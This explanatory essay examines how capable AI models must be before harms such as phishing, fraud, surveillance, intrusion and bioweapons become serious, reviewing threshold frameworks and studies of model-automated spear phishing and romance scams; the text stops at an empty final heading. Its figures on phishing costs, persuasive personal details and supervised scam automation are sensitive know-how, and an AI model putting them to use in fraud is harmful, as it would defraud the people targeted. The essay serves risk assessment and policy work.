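# How capable an AI model must be before different harms become serious

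## What a capability threshold is and which harms were expected first

AI models can contribute to harms as different as fraudulent email and biological weapons. Some of these harms require little more than cheap, fluent text, while others require a model that can stand in for an expert or work reliably for days. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or a government has decided in advance that a particular harm is serious enough to call for extra safeguards.

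Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, ranked several harms by the capability they require in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay he published in March 2025 between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He thought that large-scale phishing (tricking people, usually by email, into giving up passwords or money) needed models hardly better than those of early 2025. He thought mass surveillance probably needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needed models "quite a bit better" than those of early 2025. He placed catastrophic acts by individuals, such as making a bioweapon, among the harms that require systems better than people at nearly every task.

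The cost of human labour explains most of this ranking. A fraudster has to spend hours or days on research to deceive one victim convincingly, and a state that wants to watch everyone has to pay people to do it. A model that does such work passably and almost for free removes that limit, even if it is no cleverer than the people it replaces. Job loss requires a more capable model, one that can do enough of the work for an employer to manage without the employee. Carlini estimated at least a one in ten chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. Computer intrusion has no clear place in the ranking. Carlini grouped cheap, large-scale attacks with phishing, and he set aside models that find unknown flaws in major software because he considered their danger obvious.

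Ranking harms by the capability they require doesn't show how severe they are or when they will happen. But Carlini expected the most extreme outcomes to come after the milder ones, which would leave time to react. He conceded that this argument fails if models go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks.

The last place in the ranking is also open to question. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, November 2025) returns to the same harms with a less demanding example, in which a model knows the exact steps for producing a bioweapon and guides an untrained person who has access to a laboratory. Carlini had heard that a specialist in biology could probably do this already. Matching one specialist takes much less capability than surpassing everyone, so the harm's place in the ranking depends heavily on which of the two it requires. The sections below use measurements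 from 2025 and 2026 to test the whole ranking, harm by harm.

### Capability and risk

A capability level is what a model can do, how reliably and at what cost, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same model performs differently with and without a web browser, and often performs better when it can use more computing power on an answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities change with the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software. A capability threshold is a capability level chosen in advance. Under Anthropic's definition, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model that reaches this level requires upgraded safeguards.

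A risk threshold, by contrast, sets how likely and how severe a harm can be before people consider it unacceptable, whatever capability causes it. Older industries have had such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation guidance, under which the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

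On principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer the risk threshold, because it concerns the harm itself. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and the reason is measurement. A developer can give a model a set of tasks and score the results. To estimate risk, the developer would have to know how often an attack will happen and how bad it will be, and there are few past incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge also sits in different places: companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups and on weak points in society. A company with a product to release has, besides, an incentive to arrive at a low number. (The computing power that goes into training a model is easier still to measure, but it lies even further from harm, and the three authors would use it only as a first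 filter.)

Capability is therefore an imperfect proxy for risk. It leaves out how many people want to do harm, how able and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be stricter than the danger warrants. They can also be inconsistent, so that a company unintentionally tolerates far more risk from one capability than from another. Inconsistency is the bigger problem when comparing harms, because two thresholds that look equally cautious may correspond to very different amounts of damage.

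*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one remedy. It argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm (the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success) and should take account of release conditions, meaning who can use a model and under what checks. Access might be open to anyone who downloads the model, or limited to the paying public, a vetted group, or the developer's own staff. The paper uses this approach to propose a minimum threshold for computer attacks, though important quantities are still uncertain. Data are scarcer for biology, where a key missing input is expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage.

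### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools available. The baseline is the success rate, or the amount of harm, without the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure uplift, an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with access to an AI system and researchers compare their results with a baseline such as internet access alone. A model may provide a lot of alarming information and still give little uplift if a search engine would have done as well.

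Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds state increases in absolute terms because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Fraud is so common that even a small percentage increase can mean many more victims. If a type of attack is very rare, a large percentage increase may add little to the expected number of deaths, unless a single successful attack would kill a great many people.

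Choosing the baseline is hard. It could be a world without AI, one that already contains last year's models, or one that also contains competitors' models. Each new model looks less dangerous against a baseline that includes its predecessors, even while total harm rises. If companies also counted the systems they expect their rivals to release, each could use its rivals' recklessness to excuse its own. Koessler and colleagues leave the choice open and ask only that whoever sets a threshold define the baseline clearly.

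### Crime, surveillance and lost jobs

Carlini's ranking includes three rather different kinds of harm. Phishing, computer intrusion and weapons-making are crimes that users commit, so they count as misuse, which is harm caused by a person who uses a model for a harmful purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), adds that the use must go against the developer's intent.

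Surveillance doesn't fit this definition well. A police force that uses a monitoring system to watch people is doing what the supplier intended, and may well be acting legally. Carlini still classifies mass surveillance as misuse. That label is defensible if one judges the purpose by its effect on the people watched, but it has a practical drawback, because most safeguards against misuse are designed for cases where the developer and the authorities are on the same side against the user. If the user is the state or a large customer, nobody may be in a position to refuse.

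Job displacement is a structural harm, meaning that it results from many ordinary uses together and no one has to intend it. Under Shah and colleagues' test, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's safety controls, would not have prevented it. An employer who automates a call centre, for example, has not misused the system. Bengio and colleagues also class labour market effects as "systemic risks", separate from malicious use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, finding that crime and misuse have already done considerable real-world harm, while effects on employment and education are building up gradually. The distinction affects who is responsible. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold that covers only a system's direct effects, which would include harm from malicious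 users but exclude harm to displaced workers.

It still makes sense to put all of these on one scale, because fraudsters, intelligence agencies and employers use the same general-purpose models, and an improvement that helps one of them, such as fewer errors over a long task, tends to help the others. If the harms need different levels of capability, a society that knows those levels can tell roughly what to prepare for next. Carlini also wanted people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction to see their concerns as points on the same spectrum, so that they would stop fighting each other.

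The scale is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A model can therefore be capable enough to matter for fraud but not for laboratory work, and no single score captures that difference. They also define systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". For example, a model good enough to replace translators won't displace any until companies adopt it. Each harm requires a minimum level of capability, but unemployment especially may come long after models reach that level.

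### The GPT-2 episode

Developers were trying to judge such levels well before anyone wrote thresholds down. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked content, and automate spam and phishing.

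The model was weak by later standards. It produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but did worse on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

OpenAI then began what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one after another and watching for abuse between them. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version, released in February, was 8% of the size of the full model. A version with 345 million parameters followed in May, and in August OpenAI was still saying that malicious use of its 774-million-parameter model could change its plan for the largest one.

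The full version of GPT-2 came out that November. Research partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, and its text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a survey, barely above the 6.72 of the next smaller version. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some people online had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but there was no sign that anyone had done it. The company expected misuse to become more likely if such models' outputs became more reliable and coherent.

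Carlini had attended a dinner in San Francisco that OpenAI hosted to discuss the model's implications. He represented Google and planned to argue that the caution was unreasonable. Six years later he concluded that he had been right for the wrong reasons. In his view, GPT-2 harmed nobody only because it was too incompetent, and people had been right to worry about what later models of the same kind could do. Nobody could have verified his claim of "exactly zero damage", and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Still, OpenAI had named plausible harms without stating how good a model would have to be to cause each of them, which made it easy to mistake the uneventful release of one weak model for evidence about the whole technology.

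### How capable models are in December 2026

Frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, now do much more than predict plausible paragraphs. Many work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The World Internet Conference describes a shift over the past year from generating information to executing tasks, and reports that some systems match or exceed human baselines on particular kinds of work.

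Models are improving so quickly that older evidence about them can be misleading. Carlini cites a test of difficult science questions on which people without the relevant expertise score about 28%. The best models scored 55% when researchers presented the test in 2024 and 92% by November 2025. He cautions that questions written to distinguish between human students may be a poor guide to how well a model will do other work.

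The length of the tasks a model can finish is more informative for most of the harms in the ranking. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents around the end of 2025 could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is out of date, because the strongest models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

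Models differ in access as well as ability. Developers keep some models on their own servers, where they can monitor use and cut off abusers. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and alter it. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

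## Why some harms need less capable models than others

Every harm in Carlini's ranking could come from the same model, yet some of them need far less from it than others. The formula behind the thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* helps to explain the difference:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

In a hypothetical case, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year. A model that doubled any one of these three factors would raise the harm to $100,000, and a model that doubled all three would raise it to $400,000. But some factors take more capability to double than others. Almost any model can write twice as many emails, whereas doubling the chance of breaking into a well-defended bank may take expert skill.

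The harm from phishing depends mainly on the number of attempts, because each victim loses a limited sum but there are billions of potential victims. The harm from computer intrusion depends more on the chance of success, since a target's defences stop most attackers. A successful biological attack could do so much harm that a slightly better chance of success matters even if only a handful of people ever try. Surveillance and job loss fit the formula more loosely. Each person a state watches, or each job an employer tries to automate, can be counted as an attempt, though the people involved don't think of it that way.

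*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to nine kinds of computer crime, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, giving four factors. No single factor drove the added risk across the nine scenarios, and one that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another. The best AI of late 2025 helped amateur phishing most, because models could already personalise emails and gather information about their recipients. These results are tentative, as most of the estimates came from language models prompted to answer as experts. Nine human specialists also estimated one scenario, and they expected much larger increases in risk than the models did.

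### Tolerance of failure

An unreliable model can be valuable to a fraudster and nearly worthless to someone trying to make a weapon, because the fraudster can make many more attempts. For example, if a fraudster sends a million messages and 99% of them fail, there are still 10,000 victims. Someone making a weapon may get only one attempt before the materials run out or the police arrive. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hacking for profit. If 1% or even 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminals lose only that share of the potential value.

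Relying on many attempts only works if failures do the attacker little harm and don't give them away. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that attacks reaching millions of people are hard to miss, so they alert defenders and attract competing criminals. The attempts also have to differ from one another. According to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), worms and networks of hijacked computers already make enormous numbers of attempts, but they repeat the same technique, so a given target usually stops all of them or none. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. AI could provide the variety that existing automated attacks lack.

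A model's mistakes sometimes harm people other than its operator. When a surveillance system raises a false alarm, the person it wrongly flags suffers, and the agency running it may hardly notice. Carlini doubts that people in power would care about wrongly flagging one person in a few thousand if they could justify the system somehow. Surveillance might therefore begin with models that make many mistakes, for reasons more political than statistical.

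Researchers can partly measure how much more capable a model must be to do a task reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses a "time horizon", which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) calculates that if an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its horizon at 99% success would be about one seventieth of its horizon at 50%. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, so on that assumption agents would reach 99% success on a task about four years after they reached 50%.

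Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts Gus Hamilton's finding that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, which implies that the 99% horizon is probably even shorter than he had estimated. But two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". The four-year figure is therefore too precise, but a harm that tolerates failure should still become feasible well before an equally long one that doesn't.

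### Length of the attack chain

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to succeed. One simulated intrusion used to test models has 32 steps. At a hypothetical success rate of 95% per step, a chain of that length would succeed 19.4% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it would succeed 72.5% of the time, so a gain of four percentage points per step nearly quadruples the chance of overall success. The same gain would help much less with a fraud that consists of one persuasive email.

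The steps don't have to be independent for this multiplication to work. Murray and colleagues, for instance, asked for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one has. Real attacks also include alternatives. An intruder might get into a network through either a deceptive email or a software flaw, and needs only one to work. If each route has an independent 30% chance, both fail 49% of the time, so the intruder has a 51% chance of getting in. Extra routes can offset the drop in the overall chance of success that required steps cause, so the number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to its difficulty if several of them have substitutes.

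Second tries have a similar effect. If an agent could attempt each of the 32 steps twice, and the second try were as likely to succeed as the first, a reliability of 95% per step would become 99.75%, and the whole chain would succeed about 92% of the time. This assumes that the agent notices its failures and that nobody else notices them. So an agent that recovers well from mistakes can get through a long chain without being very accurate at each step.

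Making more attempts compensates less for an unreliable model than one might expect. Lohn treats each defence as an independent barrier that fails with probability *p*, so an attempt gets past *n* defences with probability *p* to the power *n*. In one of his examples, there are ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, and the chance that any of five attempts gets through is about one in a thousand. At the same failure rate, eight or nine more defences would offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. An attacker facing many defences therefore gains more from a better model than from many more copies of the same one.

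Lohn's result changes if attackers learn from failed attempts. In the extreme case, where each defence stops an attacker once and never again, the attacker needs only two attempts per defence. The outcome then depends on whether the defenders notice the probing in time. The models also leave out the possibility that defences share a weakness, which would make adding more of them less useful.

Real steps are less uniform than this arithmetic suggests. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the deliberately easy task of looking up a number for each word in a supplied list and keeping a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without intermediate reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of an error-free total by the fifteenth turn. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on, partly because earlier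 mistakes in the record made further mistakes more likely. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and those models could manage much longer tasks.

These results seem to conflict with Hamilton's finding that failure becomes less likely as a task continues. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that the evidence behind that finding is inconclusive because some tasks may be harder than others. Such differences can make the risk of failure appear to fall when success rates are compared across tasks of different lengths, even if the risk is constant or rising within every task. Zhao then ran two reasoning models on longer and shorter versions of the same task. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Because the task was synthetic and both models were open, the result may not carry over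 to frontier agents, but it suggests that testing a model on each step separately could overestimate how well it would do on the whole chain.

### Break-even cost

A model that is no more persuasive than a person can still make a fraud profitable by lowering the cost of researching victims. For example, if a fraud succeeds 2% of the time and brings in $2,000 when it does, the average attempt returns $40. A person who spends $100 worth of time researching each victim loses $60 per attempt, but would make $39.50 by using a model that does the research for $0.50.

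The break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success, so the person needs to succeed 5% of the time and the model only 0.025%, or once in 4,000 attempts. A fall in cost can therefore make a harm profitable at a level of skill that was previously too low.

Security researchers described this constraint years before anyone used language models for fraud. According to Herley, a crime is profitable only if the average gain across successful and failed attempts exceeds the full cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people adds very little to the cost. Generic phishing is scalable, but spear phishing, which uses information about the particular victim, wasn't, because someone had to do the research each time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example that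 knowing the name of a user's dog may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that criminals who put work into each victim have to pick unusually valuable ones. Most people were safe from such attacks because the likely gain didn't justify the work.

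Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would change which attacks are profitable. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. An application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small applications alone. For similar reasons, they have treated all their victims the same way, even when a tailored demand would have earned more. Carlini and colleagues argued that cheap models make both small targets and tailored attacks more worthwhile, even though they considered the models of the time worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

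An AI agent that fails at almost every attempt can still roughly pay for itself if each attempt costs little. In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, ran an agent based on GPT-5 in simulated attacks on 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agent found profitable flaws in only two contracts, a success rate of less than 0.1%, but each run cost an average of $1.22. The attacks would have brought in $3,694, slightly more than the $3,476 the whole exercise cost, not counting the researchers' own time. The margin looks wider for fraud. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, puts the cost of automatically personalising a phishing email at about $0.03, and *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

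Break-even cost matters less to attackers who aren't after money. A terrorist group doesn't need to make a profit, and a government can pay for an intrusion out of its defence budget. Employers, however, make a calculation similar to a fraudster's. They compare a worker's wage with the price of the model plus the cost of checking and correcting its output, so a cheap model that needs constant supervision may not save them any money.

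A cheaper model also does little for a criminal if most of the crime's cost comes from something the model doesn't do. Herley gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept a reversible payment and send the money on irreversibly. A thief can use each mule only once or twice before payments start to bounce. Stealing more passwords therefore brings in hardly any more money unless the thief also finds more mules.

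### Steps the model cannot do

Some steps in an attack chain are beyond any model that works only with text and software. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), an analysis from a Washington research institute, gives several examples. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or fissile material. It can help design an experiment but can't provide the biological materials, and it can write propaganda but can't provide an audience that trusts the source.

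Such steps limit what better models can achieve. If a project's planning stage succeeds 50% of the time and its laboratory stage succeeds 4% of the time, the overall chance of success is 2%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise that chance only to 4%. To raise it further, the model would have to improve the laboratory work, for example by helping the person doing it find out why an experiment failed. Tests of the model's knowledge alone can't show how much such advice helps, so measuring this requires experiments with people in laboratories.

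Computer crime has fewer of these limits because most of it happens online. CSIS gives this as one reason dangerous capabilities have arrived sooner there than in biology. But a faster model doesn't make every step faster. As Lohn points out, a phishing attack has to wait for a person to read the message, and a thief can't copy files faster than the network allows.

### The attacker's starting point

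Attackers start with different resources, which the discussion so far has left out. CSIS illustrates this difference with the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and the ladder is the skills, money, equipment and contacts the attacker can use to reach it. A model adds rungs to the ladder. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

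An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. In another two-stage project, a novice has a 2% chance of planning the project correctly and a 1% chance of carrying out the laboratory work. A trained expert's chances are 80% and 40%, and a state programme's are 99% and 95%. A model then improves only the planning stage for all three.

| Attacker | Planning without and with the model | Laboratory work | Overall success without and with the model |
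|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% → 80% | 1% | 0.02% → 0.8% |
| Expert | 80% → 90% | 40% | 32% → 36% |
| State programme | 99% → 100% | 95% | 94% → 95% |

The novice's chance of success rises fortyfold but stays below 1%. The expert's chance rises by only an eighth, but that is four percentage points, which is more than the novice gains. The state could already do it without the model. Novices could still account for most of the added harm if enough of them tried, so an estimate of uplift is of little use without an estimate of how many people of each kind there are.

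The order can change when attackers lack something different. Carlini and colleagues expected states to gain little from the language models of early 2025, because states already had all the hackers they needed. For nuclear weapons, CSIS cites research suggesting that AI could help states that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors, while an ordinary person would still be far from able to build a bomb. Across their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. A capability threshold based on "uplift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

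### Why thresholds can look sudden

The arithmetic of chained steps also affects how much warning people get. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula for how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate, assuming that every step is equally reliable and that any error makes the whole task fail. The number of steps is the logarithm of the success rate divided by the logarithm of the reliability per step. The last column below applies this formula to a success rate of 50%.

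| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps completed at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 14 |
| 98% | 52.4% | 34 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 693 |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 90% is a large improvement by most standards, but it has almost no visible effect on a 32-step attack. Raising it from 95% to 99% turns an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would therefore see nothing for years and then a jump. If they tracked only short tests, they might think progress was slowing, because scores would be rising only from 98% towards 100%.

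On another view, the underlying change is gradual and the jump comes from how people score it. Results from the simulated 32-step intrusion fit this view fairly well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the average number of steps completed rose from 11 for a model released in November 2025 to 16 and then 22 for models released over the following five months, while complete intrusions went from none to two in ten tries for one model and six in ten for another. Success also rises with computing power, so a model that never finishes under one limit might finish under a higher one. The point at which the harm becomes possible therefore depends partly on how much an attacker is willing to spend on computing power.

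Differences between victims also make harm rise more gradually as models improve. Attacking a poorly protected company takes fewer steps than attacking a well-protected one, and some people are profitable to defraud at $10 an attempt, others only at 10 cents. As models become better and cheaper, attacks become feasible or profitable against one group of victims after another. Total harm is therefore less likely to rise suddenly for fraud, which has millions of different targets, than for an attack that only a few groups would attempt.

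Even when AI improves gradually on average, its ability to carry out an attack can jump suddenly. If 31 steps each succeed 99% of the time and the last succeeds 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. A new model that improved only the last step, to 99%, would raise the attack's success rate to 72.5%, while the average reliability per step would rise by only about three percentage points. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in the explanations behind their estimates, which often mentioned narrow bottlenecks that were holding back much greater offensive capabilities. In attacks on large infrastructure, for example, the bottleneck was sophisticated exploits, which the AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with.

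## Phishing and fraud

Phishing comes first in Carlini's ranking, but frauds that begin with a deceptive message require very different levels of capability from a model. In generic phishing everyone gets the same text, such as a false warning that a password has expired, and any model that writes fluently can produce it. Spear phishing requires the model to pick out the right person from search results, judge which facts matter and build a believable request around them. In a long-running scam, such as a false romance or a fake investment, the fraudster talks to the victim for weeks before asking for a large sum. A model doing this alone would have to keep an invented life consistent over hundreds of messages and answer the victim's doubts. So a model may be much more capable than generic phishing requires and still fail at long-running scams.

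Carlini's argument about cost applies mainly to spear phishing, where researching one victim can take hundreds of dollars' worth of a person's time. He adds that few people are ruthless enough to take an elderly person's life savings, a restraint that models lack. If cost is what limits spear phishing, automated emails could do serious harm well before they were as good as a skilled fraudster's.

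### Experiments from 2016 to 2024

Automated spear phishing is older than chatbots. In 2016 the security researchers John Seymour and Philip Tully presented a neural network that wrote tweets to individual Twitter users based on their posts. In a test on 90 users, its click-through rate was between 30% and 66%. Tweets are short and often careless, which probably made clumsy text less noticeable. In a 2022 mathematical model of how AI might change computer attacks, Lohn and Jackson's optimistic case for automated phishing was a 30% click rate, which equaled that of human experts but was only the low end of the 2016 result.

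Language models made personalised phishing emails cheap before anyone had shown that the emails were good enough to work. For *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Julian Hazell generated personalised emails for more than 600 members of the British Parliament. Each cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell never sent them, so their success rate is unknown. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) measured click rates in an experiment with 112 people. GPT-4's emails achieved rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%. According to the paper, a language model also makes a personalised email cost little more than a generic one, which gives attackers more reason to personalise.

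Bethany and colleagues tested fluent text on a much larger group in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024). They sent phishing emails styled as internal messages to about 9,000 employees of a large public university. Emails written by a language model worked about as well as those written by professional communicators. But the model's emails were not tailored to each recipient, so the result concerns only the first of the three levels.

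Heiding, Lermen and colleagues then automated the research on targets as well as the writing, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into four groups. The share who clicked was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for emails where a person had helped the model. According to the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the tool's profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

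The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the tie with human experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, one click moves the rate by four percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points. The experts also only partly personalised their emails, using a cross-disciplinary project that would appeal to many kinds of researcher. They might have done better with a separate email for each person.

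### The field study of 2026

A much larger experiment found that people were still clearly better at phishing than language models. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that regularly tests its staff with fake phishing emails. They had addresses for 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Language models personalised emails to 3,310 of these employees, and a senior researcher wrote to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic messages, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

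The researcher's personalised emails had a click rate of 24.2%, and the models' had 10.0%. Generic messages had a click rate of 4.1% when a human wrote them and 3.7% when GPT-4o did, so a better writer made no visible difference when everyone got the same text.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by models almost triples the click rate. That comparison is too generous to the models, because most recipients of generic emails had no public information and such people seem to click less on anything. The study also sent generic emails to some people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

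| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Extensive | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not tested | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Personalising the model's generic message raised the click rate by about two thirds for people with little or moderate public information about them, and hardly at all for people with a lot. The generic figures in the first three rows are rough because each comes from only about 100 people and a handful of clicks.

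The drop for people with extensive information is surprising, because more facts should make for a better email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, so the emails were less tailored to the recipient. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, though their slightly lower click rates on generic emails were not statistically significant. If the models mainly caused the drop, stronger ones could do better. The study used small open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which an attacker might also use to avoid detection. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

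The models compare far better with the researcher on cost than on click rate. The 4,010 emails cost about $120 in total, or $0.03 each, which comes to roughly $0.30 per click. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, the researcher's seven minutes per email would cost $3.50, or about $14.50 per click. To match the models' cost per click, the researcher would have had to work for about $0.62 an hour.

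Generic phishing is even cheaper, because everyone gets the same text. Among people with little or moderate public information about them, personalised emails got about five more clicks per hundred than the model's generic message. Each extra click cost about 60 cents, so personalising would be very profitable for a criminal if even one in a thousand of those clicks led to a loss equal to the price of a typical used car.

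### When personal details help

More information doesn't always make a better phishing email, and *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. It asked 180 US workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the model was given only their workplace, and 43.0% when it was also given their name, role and responsibilities, along with a colleague and a shared project. They knew the emails were fake, so these stated intentions are probably a poor guide to real click rates. Participants' explanations are more useful. Details that fitted a person's routine made an email credible, while wrong ones revealed it as fake, as when a message mentioned lesson plans to someone who didn't write any.

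In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Human raters found such emails less suspicious than real phishing messages, although a typical email used only one or two facts about its target and the model invented the rest. The study measured ratings, and nobody received the emails as an attack. Personal context was known to make phishing more effective long before language models. The paper cites earlier work in which using a person's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

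A convincing email seems to need only one or two correct, relevant facts, which helps explain how small models could do fairly well. But a confident mistake about the recipient's life makes it unconvincing. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, which matters more as the message becomes more specific.

### Conversations that last for weeks

Evidence on long-running scams is thinner. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders about "romance baiting", a fraud in which the scammer builds intimacy by text before steering the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. They estimated that 87% of the labour consists of routine conversational tasks that a model could take over. Scam organisations were already using models widely.

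In a blinded, week-long experiment, participants trusted a language model more than human operators, and 46% complied with the model's request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The result is striking because the model outperformed people at the task that looks hardest. But the sample was small, and complying with a researcher's request is very different from handing over one's savings.

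Many of these frauds also last longer than a week. Suppose a scam lasts 60 days and one serious slip ruins it. A model with a 99% chance of avoiding such a slip each day would complete the scam 55% of the time, and one with a 98% chance would complete it 30% of the time. Real victims may forgive an odd reply, particularly from someone they have come to like, so the reliability a model needs could be lower.

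A model can help criminals without running the whole scam, because one person can supervise many conversations, correct mistakes and take over when money comes up. Full automation is much harder. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold in Meta's safety framework for scams that run without people, from grooming the victim to moving the funds. Models will probably let one worker do the job of ten well before they reach that threshold, and that alone could do a great deal of damage.

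### From clicks to losses

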